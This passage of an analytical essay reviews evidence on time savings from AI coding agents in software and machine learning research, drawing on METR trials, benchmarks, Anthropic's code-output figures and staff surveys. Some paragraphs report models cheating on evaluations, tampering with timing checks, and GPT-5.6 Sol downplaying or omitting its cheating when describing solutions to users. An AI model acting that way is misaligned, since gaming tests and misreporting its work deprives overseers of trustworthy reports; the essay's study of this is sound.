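METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) offers some evidence about working with several agents. It covers 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and the analysis compared this with the time staff actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure averaged at least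 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

These factors are soft upper bounds because people chose which tasks to give to the AI, and the AI model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same work. Running more agents also may not have caused the larger savings. Still, a trial that times issues one by one could miss much of what an engineer gains by supervising several agents at once.

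Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Because Codex is a software product, this is better evidence about programming at a frontier company than about running experiments there.

The slowdown in METR's first trial doesn't rule out large gains elsewhere. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if the average effect varied as much as it does in medical and economic trials. The 95% range runs from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. Machine learning engineers could therefore have saved a lot of time with AI in early 2025, but they could also have lost even more than METR's developers did.

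### METR's second trial

METR's second trial tests this view better because it used newer tools and more varied projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial covered 143 open-source projects and that its developers had a median of ten years' experience. AI saved returning developers an estimated 18% of their time and new recruits an estimated 4%, though a small slowdown remains possible for both groups.

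*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, correctly points out that METR did not present the 18% as a new finding, although some people have quoted it as one. METR calls the data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants and regards the trial as very weak evidence for the size of the change.

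### The tasks and developers that went missing

When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, for fear of having to do them by hand.

Holding back even one such task can change a trial's result substantially. For example, a developer might have ten ordinary two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. A trial of only the ordinary tasks would find a time ratio of 0.96. Across all eleven tasks, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 21.2, a ratio of 0.53.

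This assumes the developer would have done the 20-hour task without AI. Otherwise the task doesn't belong on the old list of tasks, and 0.96 is the right ratio. The developers' survey answers don't show how many of the missing tasks they would have done without AI.

Some developers refused to take part, and a growing share told METR they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen themselves. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, and METR thinks the lower rate probably discouraged people too, although it believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason. Those who stayed away were probably the developers who expected the most from AI, and some of them may gain as much from it as they expect.

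Even after tasks were submitted and randomly assigned, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the tasks they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made time hard to record. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something unrelated for 40 minutes while the agent runs, then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The developer might record 20 minutes or an hour. If the task takes 50 minutes by hand, the time ratio is 0.4 with the first figure and 1.2 with the second. METR considers this a smaller problem than the missing tasks and developers, but it probably matters more for people who run many agents.

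One possible bias would instead make trials overstate the gain. *Cyborg evals* argues that software engineers now depend so much on AI that they are slower without it than engineers were before AI tools existed. If so, the comparison group in a trial would be slower than it used to be, which would make AI look more helpful. METR still thinks the second trial's estimates are probably lower bounds on the true gain for the developers who took part.

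Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. Ruben Bloom, a participant, wrote afterwards that well-scoped tasks had seemed suitable for the study. Bloom left out large, open-ended work on new code because it was harder to describe as a task, even though AI might have sped it up more. Bloom also didn't want to risk losing access to AI on especially important or daunting tasks.

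On this account, the trial may have missed the work that most resembles machine learning research, where exploratory analysis is often open-ended and code is often new. But Bloom had no measured time for the tasks left out. METR's individual estimate for Bloom ranged from a 40% saving to a 200% increase in time, so it doesn't settle whether AI helped even on the tasks Bloom submitted.

### Small projects and large expected savings

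In METR's second trial, the estimated time saving was 4% for new recruits and 18% for returning developers. METR drew the recruits from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, so they should have gained more than the returning developers if AI is much more useful on small new projects.

The gap between the groups is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance and is not evidence that small projects do worse. The recruits' own interval is better evidence against the view that trials understate the gain, because it ends at a saving of 15%. If AI had halved the time for most of the tasks they submitted, the trial would have shown it.

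Still, this tests the argument about disposable code only indirectly. Not all of the new projects were small, and the published estimates don't separate the small ones from the rest. Even a small open-source project, unlike an engineer's script for a single chart, usually has users who need it to keep working after the next change.

TFD looked for larger gains within the same data. It estimated a time saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD tried several cutoffs and picked one that favoured a large difference, so 12% is a generous figure. The estimates have no confidence intervals, but they don't suggest that AI was several times as useful on one group of tasks as on the rest.

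TFD also roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It added the gap between the 5% and the 12% to the saving on the missing tasks, and assigned the missing developers a saving of 25%, the largest estimated for anyone in the sample. Averaging these with the observed results gave an overall saving of 20%, but TFD chose the assumptions to produce a high figure and does not offer the 20% as a best guess.

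Even that calculation can't fully solve the problem, because it uses the submitted tasks to estimate what the missing ones were like, and developers held tasks back because they expected them to be different. If everyone withholds the tasks that AI speeds up tenfold, the remaining data will show modest variation in speedup, however much it truly varies.

The table below uses the reweighting formula to show how much the withheld tasks would have to matter. It combines the new recruits' time ratio of 0.96 for the submitted tasks with two possible ratios for the withheld ones.

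| Withheld tasks' share of time before AI | Overall ratio if the withheld tasks' ratio is 0.5 | Overall ratio if the withheld tasks' ratio is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The survey figure of 30% to 50% refers to developers who withheld at least some tasks, so the withheld share of working time may be much smaller. If 40% of developers withheld tasks that made up half of their time, and everyone worked the same hours, the share would be 20%. For AI to have halved the total time, the withheld tasks would need to make up about 60% of everyone's time, even if AI cut the time spent on them by 80%. METR thinks the selection effects touched only a minority of tasks and developers. Selection could therefore fairly easily reduce a true saving of 10% or 20% to a measured 4%, but far more work would have to be missing for AI to have doubled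 these developers' speed.

The table only covers people who took part. METR suspects that the trial lost the most active AI users, who may be the people of most interest. Engineers at frontier companies probably resemble those users more than they resemble the developers who agreed to do half of their tasks without AI. The new recruits' 4% is therefore a poor estimate for these engineers, and the trial has no data for a better one.

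## How well AI handles the machine learning tasks that trials leave out

The three views disagree about whether AI is better or worse at the machine learning tasks missing from the trials than at the tasks in them, and about whether machine learning staff gain more or less from AI than other developers do. Benchmarks mainly help with the first question. Researchers have built several from real machine learning work, and some compare AI with human experts. But most score an agent working by itself, so they don't measure how much AI changes the time people take.

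### What agents achieve alone on trial-style tasks

How well AI does by itself on work like that in the trials is the baseline for judging whether it is stronger or weaker on machine learning work. The benchmark SWE-bench is a reasonable guide to that baseline. Each task gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models went from solving a few per cent of these tasks to nearly all of them in two years.

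Passing the tests is a lower standard than the one METR's developers worked to. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the test-passing solutions that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench. On a few tasks from METR's first developer trial, an agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

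Anyone who had seen only that agent's test results would probably have predicted a time saving in the trial instead of a slowdown.

### From a success rate to a time ratio

A simple model shows what is missing from an agent's score. Suppose an engineer gives every task of some kind to an agent, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. Then:

time ratio = (time to instruct and check ÷ time by hand) + (1 − success rate)

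The engineer always spends the time in the first term. The second term is the chance of having to do the whole task anyway.

| Agent's success rate | Time ratio if instructing and checking take 10% of the time by hand | Time ratio if they take 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 78% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.55 |

An agent that succeeds 78% of the time on work that is quick to check can save an engineer more time than one that succeeds 95% of the time on work that is slow to check. AI can therefore save more time on machine learning tasks than on ordinary tickets despite a lower success rate, or save less despite a higher one.

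The model assumes that the engineer notices every failure and that a failed attempt is worthless. But a failed attempt may contain most of the answer, which lowers the ratio, and an unnoticed failure can waste far more time than the task itself takes. The success rate also depends on who gives the instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often and got more work out of each instruction. A benchmark that gives every agent the same written prompt does not measure this effect.

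### Short optimisation experiments

The best comparisons between AI and humans cover experiments that last a few hours and have a numerical score. METR's 2024 benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of seven such problems, including speeding up a fine-tuning script and writing a fast GPU kernel. Human experts and AI agents worked under the same conditions. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. These agents found easy improvements quickly but made poor use of extra time.

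A more recent test of the same general type suggests that humans no longer have the advantage over a working day. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

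In a footnote, Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a company's training code takes only 10% longer than the minimum the hardware allows, no agent can make it more than 1.1 times as fast. The comparison with the researcher is more useful because the agent and the researcher started from the same code, but it leaves out the time people spent choosing the goal and writing the correctness checks.

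The NanoGPT Speedrun has a longer history of human attempts. Contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model on eight GPUs, and the code for each new record is public. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), METR classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Four of the records are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent.

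| Record | AI system | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better distributed training, and a change to how the model's layers connect |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one kernel |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient use of memory in a kernel |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training |

METR rated none of the four agent records as a deep idea. It does not treat this as evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, since four is a small sample and recent human records look similar. Specialised teams built all four systems, and nobody knows how much their human partners directed them, how many attempts failed, or how much computing power they used. Without that information, we can't tell from the records how much labour the agents saved.

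By METR's classification, most of the speedrun's progress did not depend on deep ideas. Shallow and moderate contributions made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ideas added a further factor of about 1.5. One of the shallow or moderate contributions, moving to a newly released software library, gave a 30% speedup. An agent that never has a deep idea could therefore still do much of this kind of work. However, people made the 21-fold gain partly by using published techniques. Agents may already know these from their training data, but that advantage runs out as a project catches up with the published research.

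It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, began in the speedrun and later helped train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Other tricks may work only on small models, and METR notes that the biggest efficiency gains in the field have come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a NanoGPT test in which an agent with one GPU tries to reach a target in as little training time as possible. The score is the percentage by which the agent reduces the starting code's training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, making training about 3.6 times as fast as with the starting code. GPT-6 Astra did better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says the test does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate training runs at the frontier.

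Agents seem to do less well when the experiment has a clear score but many ways to improve it. PostTrainBench Lite gives an agent a small pretrained model, one GPU and five hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark. The agent has to choose the data, the training method and the intermediate checks. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models often relied on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably carry out a full training plan across different models and goals. With more time to reason, they sometimes fitted their choices too closely to the evaluation and performed worse.

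AI looks stronger on short experiments with a fixed score than on the tasks in the trials. On some of these experiments it beats a skilled researcher's result by a wide margin, while many of its fixes for open-source projects still need a person's attention before anyone would merge them. Checking the results of an experiment also takes little effort if the score is trustworthy. AI's advantage shrinks when it has to plan a series of experiments, and the evidence covers only small models.

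### Processor kernels

Quentin Anthony's 2025 complaint that models were poor at low-level systems code was reasonable for the tools of that time, but agents could already do well on isolated problems. On RE-Bench's kernel problem, one agent wrote a faster kernel than any human expert did. Early in 2025, METR also tested models on KernelBench, a public set of calculations for which the agent writes GPU code. The best setup made the calculations run about 1.8 times as fast on average.

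Two of the four AI-credited records in the speedrun came from kernel work. The speedrun is a harder test of this work than KernelBench because people had already put its code through dozens of rounds of speed improvements.

OpenAI's KernelGen 1P test is more directly relevant to the argument that models lack examples to learn from, because an agent has to write kernels for OpenAI's own hardware, and there should be hardly any public code for such chips. The agent is given reference materials, correctness tests and a program that times the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra performs strongly and can work out the hardware's constraints, and it said much the same about GPT-5.6 Sol.

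This suggests that good documentation and fast feedback can make up for a shortage of examples. It fits Anthony's experience that models did much better once he showed them a similar kernel. But OpenAI could have trained its models on its private kernels, so another company's engineers might not get the same results on their own chips.

The test has no published human comparison, so "strongly" could mean better than an expert or only better than the starting code. It also covers one kernel at a time. Engineers who split a training run across thousands of GPUs have to coordinate computation with communication, and a kernel that is fastest on its own may slow the whole run if it competes with the network for memory.

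An agent can also record a fast time without writing a good kernel. OpenAI lists shortcuts that the test has to rule out, such as moving the calculation to the CPU or tampering with the timing. An engineer who uses an agent for this work needs similar safeguards, and building them takes time that the agent's score does not include.

AI probably no longer looks weaker on single kernels than on trial tasks, and it may be stronger where correctness and speed are both easy to test. There is too little evidence to make the same comparison for systems code more broadly. OpenAI's low estimated success rate on the code that runs finished models for users suggests that strength on kernels may not extend to all the code around them.

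### Debugging real research experiments

OpenAI has built two tests from problems in its own past work. The older one, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, used 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Early models solved only a few per cent of them. OpenAI dropped the test when it released GPT-5.6, because a review had found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. The low scores are therefore a poor measure of how good the models were at debugging. Some real problems can be solved only by running a new experiment or asking a colleague what changed last week, and an agent that can do neither would fail however well it reasoned.

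The replacement contains 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. With so few bugs, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 63% to 88%, even if we treat them as a random sample of OpenAI's problems. OpenAI calls the result a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but says it is below the level it associates with "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

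These bugs take longer than most tasks in the developer trials, which affects the likely time ratio. Suppose a bug takes 16 hours to find by hand, and an engineer needs an hour and a half to brief the agent and check its explanation. With a 78% success rate, the ratio is 1.5 ÷ 16 + 0.22 = 0.31. For a two-hour open-source issue with the same success rate and an hour of instructing and checking, it is 1 ÷ 2 + 0.22 = 0.72. The checking times are invented, but when most of the work is finding the answer, an agent can save a lot of time even if it often fails.

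OpenAI chose debugging partly because it often suits AI, since it involves searching through a lot of information without building anything new. That description fits a bug whose cause is visible in the code or logs much better than one caused by a processor that goes wrong once every ten days. In the earlier example of a jump in the loss, faster reading would have saved perhaps an hour or two, but the engineers would still have had to replay training steps on the whole cluster and wait to see whether the fault came back.

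A collection of solved bugs also leaves out those that nobody has found. Agents may help find these too. While working on the speedrun, Station discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a silent failure that human contestants had missed for months. At Anthropic, a retrospective analysis found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were in a product, where incidents eventually reveal them, so the proportion could be quite different for training code.

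An agent's account of its work is not always reliable. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, the model often played down or left out its cheating when it described the solution to the user, although it had called the method cheating in its private reasoning. The test deliberately encouraged this behaviour, but an engineer who accepts a confident explanation of why a model improved could still end up with the kind of hidden error that debugging is meant to remove.

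AI looks at least as strong on bugs that leave evidence in code and logs as it does on trial tasks, and the time saved per bug could well be larger. No comparable test covers hardware faults or slow, ambiguous failures.

### Work with an unclear goal

Anthropic has published success rates from its own staff's sessions with Claude, including work without a goal fixed in advance. An AI model sorted the tasks into four levels, which *RSI Is the New AGI* lists as trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. A task counts as open-ended when both the solution and the criteria for success are unclear.

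Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. On trivial tasks, it rose from just under 80% in September 2025 to about 90% in May 2026. The gap between the two kinds of task therefore shrank from roughly 50 percentage points to about 14.

This supports the view that AI can handle research work, but the measure is fairly loose. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In open-ended work, a wrong answer may look convincing enough that nobody corrects it. If a researcher accepted a mistaken explanation for a drop in a benchmark score, the session would probably count as a success.

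The mix of tasks also changed from month to month. Staff who noticed Claude improving may have given it harder problems, which would make the true improvement larger than 50 points. They may also have learned which open-ended problems to keep for themselves, which would make the true improvement smaller. The four levels cover Anthropic's engineering in general, so they don't isolate the analysis of experiments.

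One experiment at Anthropic covers a whole research project. Agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The result is a share of a gap:

share recovered = (score achieved − score of the weak supervisor) ÷ (score with correct answers − score of the weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model scored 80 when trained on correct answers, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with each other.

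The result is impressive, and stronger than one would expect from the developer trials. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring method, which turned an open question into the task of improving a score. The winning approach also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. In an ordinary research project, someone has to notice that kind of failure and decide what to try instead.

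Anthropic tested that sort of decision separately. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and had each propose a next step. Another Claude model then judged whether the AI's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

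The test selected those moments because the researchers had chosen poorly, so beating their choices is not very hard. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been good, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taking 64% and 20% at face value, the AI would win half of all comparisons only if researchers went wrong at about 68% of such moments. Most experienced researchers presumably do better than that. The AI's suggestions could still save time as a second opinion, particularly if a researcher can recognise a better idea after seeing it.

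In the sessions that Anthropic analysed for its study of expertise, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. This is consistent with AI still looking weaker at deciding what to do, and a trial that gives developers well-defined tickets leaves out much of that work.

AI therefore looks somewhat weaker on open-ended work than on trial tasks, though the difference was much larger a year ago. It is weakest at choosing the research question. Once a person has chosen the question and how to score the answer, AI may be better at research than at maintaining a large open-source library.

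### Large runs and the limits of testing

No public benchmark covers distributed training across thousands of processors or the infrastructure that supports it. The speedrun's AI-credited improvement to distributed training ran on eight GPUs. The gap matters less for experiment infrastructure, because that work resembles ordinary software engineering and Claude's two-hour diagnosis of the crashing training jobs gives no sign that AI is worse at it. However, that was one incident that Anthropic chose to publish, so it is weak evidence of average performance. The evidence doesn't show whether AI is better or worse at full-scale distributed training than at trial tasks.

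Such a test may never exist because of its cost. At the earlier figure of $20,000 an hour for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, having two engineers each work on a single problem for 32 hours would require about $1.28 million in computing power, not counting the cost of running an agent. Even ordinary software tasks are becoming expensive to use as benchmarks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

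Longer tasks are needed because the existing ones are too short to measure the latest models. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half of the time. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. It then found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider that model's time horizon robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

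If simple features of a task predicted how well AI does it, one could rate untested work from a description, for instance by noting that it is long or that its result is hard to check. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on a range of factors and compared the grades with how difficult the tasks were for AI. The author became moderately more convinced that simple, measurable properties do not describe AI's strengths well. If that is right, a long feedback delay or an unclear goal is weaker evidence about AI's performance than it seems, and there is no good substitute for testing AI on the task itself.

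Rapid progress on existing tests doesn't show how well AI handles the omitted tasks either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently due to models that reason at length before answering. Two of the three, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, consist largely of problems with answers that a program can check. Engineers can use a program to check whether a kernel is faster, but not to check a judgement about whether a small model's result will hold for a large one.

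Access to a company's internal evidence is of limited help. After assessing Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it.

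## What has been measured among machine learning engineers and researchers

Trials would give the most direct evidence of whether machine learning staff gain more from AI than other developers do, but few have been run on machine learning engineers. Most of the evidence consists of records of staff working with AI, their own estimates of how much it helps, and the pace at which their company improves its models.

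### A small comparison across fields

*Up to 24% Faster* (Brychczynski, 2025) describes a 2025 test by the engineering firm Janea Systems. Twenty senior engineers, four from each of five fields, did coding tasks with and without AI and then reported on their performance. The machine learning engineers were 24% faster with AI. Front-end engineers, who build the parts of a program that users see, were 67% faster, and back-end engineers, who build the servers and databases behind it, were 56% faster. Data engineers were 10% faster, while DevOps engineers, who automate the building and release of software, were 5% slower.

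At face value, this supports the view that trials on ordinary software overstate the gain for machine learning. But Janea sells engineering services, and the article is partly an advertisement for them. Brychczynski does not report that tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so the engineers may have used it on the easier ones. "Faster" is also ambiguous. If the machine learning engineers needed 24% less time, their time ratio was 0.76, and if their speed rose by 24%, it was 0.81. For the front-end engineers, the corresponding ratios are 0.33 and 0.60.

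Four engineers per field is also very few. If each did one task with AI and one without, and the times varied as much as in METR's first trial, the 95% interval around a ratio of 0.76 would run from about 0.32 to 1.79. That range includes both the front-end result and a large slowdown.

The machine learning engineers built applications: a chat assistant that draws on a company's documents, a tool for forecasting demand, a filter for job candidates, and a system that highlights areas of concern in medical images. Some of these may require training a model, but none involves keeping a long training run going on thousands of GPUs or finding out why a model got worse. Two of the DevOps tasks may be closer to frontier work. The engineers packaged an application to run in a standard environment and set up a pipeline to build, test and deploy it, which is similar to what people who maintain experiment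 infrastructure do.

AI's machine learning solutions worked as generated 87.5% of the time, compared with about half in DevOps, but the engineers had to refine every one. They often found the generated code and statistics plainly wrong, and said the models handled large datasets poorly. They also rated their expertise and familiarity with the tools fairly low, because some of the tools or problems were new to them. Brychczynski concludes that engineers benefit more from AI when they know their field well, but in METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the work they knew best. Both could be true, since knowing a field helps people judge AI's output, while knowing a particular codebase leaves less time for AI to save. Janea's test is too small to show whether this explains the difference.

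METR's pilot experiment with a fine-tuning script was randomised, but every participant had access to AI. Neither experiment covered work on a frontier company's own training runs.

### Why transcripts give an upper bound

Studies can avoid artificial tasks by using records of real work. Amy Deng used transcripts from METR's staff to estimate time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for METR. These estimates are upper bounds because the transcripts contain only the work that people gave to an agent.

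Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week working with agents, and they produce work that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The transcripts show a 10-fold speedup, but the other 36 hours went on meetings, reading and thinking, at the usual speed. If the researcher would otherwise have done all the agents' work by hand, the week produces 76 hours' worth of work, 1.9 times as much as before. If only 8 of the 40 hours' worth of agent work was worth doing by hand, and the rest was worth almost nothing, the week produces 44 hours' worth, or 1.1 times as much.

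The low estimates are therefore more informative than the high ones. A factor of 13 is compatible with almost any real gain, but a factor of 1.5 suggests that the person at the bottom of the range wasn't working several times as fast in January 2026. The estimates cover only seven people, at an organisation that doesn't run frontier training.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's records cover far more people, and those people do the relevant kind of work. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

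Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is informative all the same. Kwa starts from a standard economic model in which the value of research depends on the amount of code and the amount of everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If code output rises by a factor M, everything else stays the same, and coding took a share β of the time before AI, then:

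gain in research output = M^β

With M at 8 and β at 0.5, researchers produce 2.83 times as much.

Kwa argues that 8 times as much code implies a large overall gain even if code is useless without the other work. In that case researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so the company would have seen that much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive. In one version of the model, where code and other work are fairly poor substitutes, coding falls to 17% of researchers' time and each hour of it yields 23 times as much code. That frees so many hours for other work that the overall gain is still a factor of 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, each hour yields 4.8 times as much code, and the gain is a factor of 2.91.

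The result is much more sensitive to β, and Kwa admits substantial uncertainty about its value. The 0.5 is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable. The formula gives 1.87 if coding takes 30% of the time and 3.48 if it takes 60%. The lack of good data on how staff divided their time before AI is therefore as much of a problem here as it is for the reweighting formula.

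The count of 8 may also be too high. In METR's first trial, ten developers finished issues both with and without AI, and their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed. If Anthropic's code has lengthened by the central estimate of 1.83 times, the real increase is about 4.4 times. With the assumption that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the gain then falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

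Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. People may write more code because coding has become more fun, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time sensibly.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. A company probably couldn't merge 8 times as much code without its engineers gaining something substantial. But the calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding, so it isn't evidence about the parts of the job that trials leave out. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

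### What technical workers report

Surveys can cover the whole job, including work that produces no code. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. On speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It asked separately about the value of their work, including how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI and how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement.

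The median answer for speed was 3 times. For the three value questions, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

METR expected answers about speed to show larger gains than answers about value, because speed also counts time saved on unimportant work. Its example is someone who spends a tenth of the week building websites that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with anything else, the average speed gain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times. If the websites hardly matter to the person's research, the gain in value is close to nothing. METR was surprised that the two kinds of answer didn't differ more.

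These answers may well be too high. Respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. METR points out that this is close to what participants in its first trial believed at about the same time, though AI was actually slowing them down. The survey reached different people, so 1.3 could still be right for its respondents.

METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought that person had gained more in speed or quantity than in value.

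As another check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep AI. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary, which is roughly consistent with a large gain. But employers get most of the benefit of faster work, so an employee's answer is weak evidence of its value. Answers also varied widely, and some people offered more than their entire estimated wage.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it studied. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that their answers were more accurate because they knew about the trial in which people misjudged their speed. But knowing about it might have made them too cautious, or their work might differ from other people's. The last possibility matters for machine learning because METR's staff do a lot of experiments and analysis. If AI helps less with that work, their low answers are evidence that trials on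 ordinary software overstate the gain for machine learning research.

In its survey, METR reports higher gains among people who use AI more and among people at startups, but doesn't compare machine learning researchers with software engineers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic has surveyed the people most relevant to this question. According to METR, fewer than 20 people answered each survey in the system cards (documents that accompany a model's release) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack.

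The reported gains have risen quickly. *wunan's shortform* quotes a discussion of one system card that gives a median of 2 times among power users and a mean above 3, so a few people gave much higher answers than the rest. Kwa reports that the median answer in a staff survey was 4 times by March 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the figure from informal staff reports at about 12 times by November.

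One problem is that nobody knows exactly what "4 times" means. One strict interpretation, which Ryan Greenblatt suggests in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having technical staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. A survey respondent who finishes four times as many pull requests could also answer "4 times" while falling far short of that standard.

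METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents think of their current tasks and imagine doing them all by hand. That would inflate their answers, as in the website example.

METR doubted the sample and the questions in the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report, and found in May 2026 that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey covered 20 people, so one answer changes the result by 5 percentage points. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but because of other evidence.

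Self-reports could still be useful for comparing groups. If machine learning staff and other developers overstate their gains by the same proportion, the ratio between their answers is correct. But METR and Anthropic asked different questions, and their respondents use different models, so comparing Anthropic's 4 with either of METR's figures (1.4 to 2, and 3) doesn't show which group gained more. For this reason, METR would like to run a similar survey inside the major AI companies.

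### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic also uses ratings from its own models to estimate the share of its research and development that AI performs. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

That is a fast change in how the company works, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't directly measure time saved. If staff would otherwise have done all of that 26% themselves, and supervising Claude took no time, AI would have cut their hours by 26% and made them about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup is lower if nobody would have done much of that work by hand, or if supervision is slow. It is higher if Claude also speeds up the 74% that people still lead, which seems likely given how much they use it. The estimate also depends on a Claude model correctly classifying whether Claude or a person led the work.

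### METR's assessment of Anthropic

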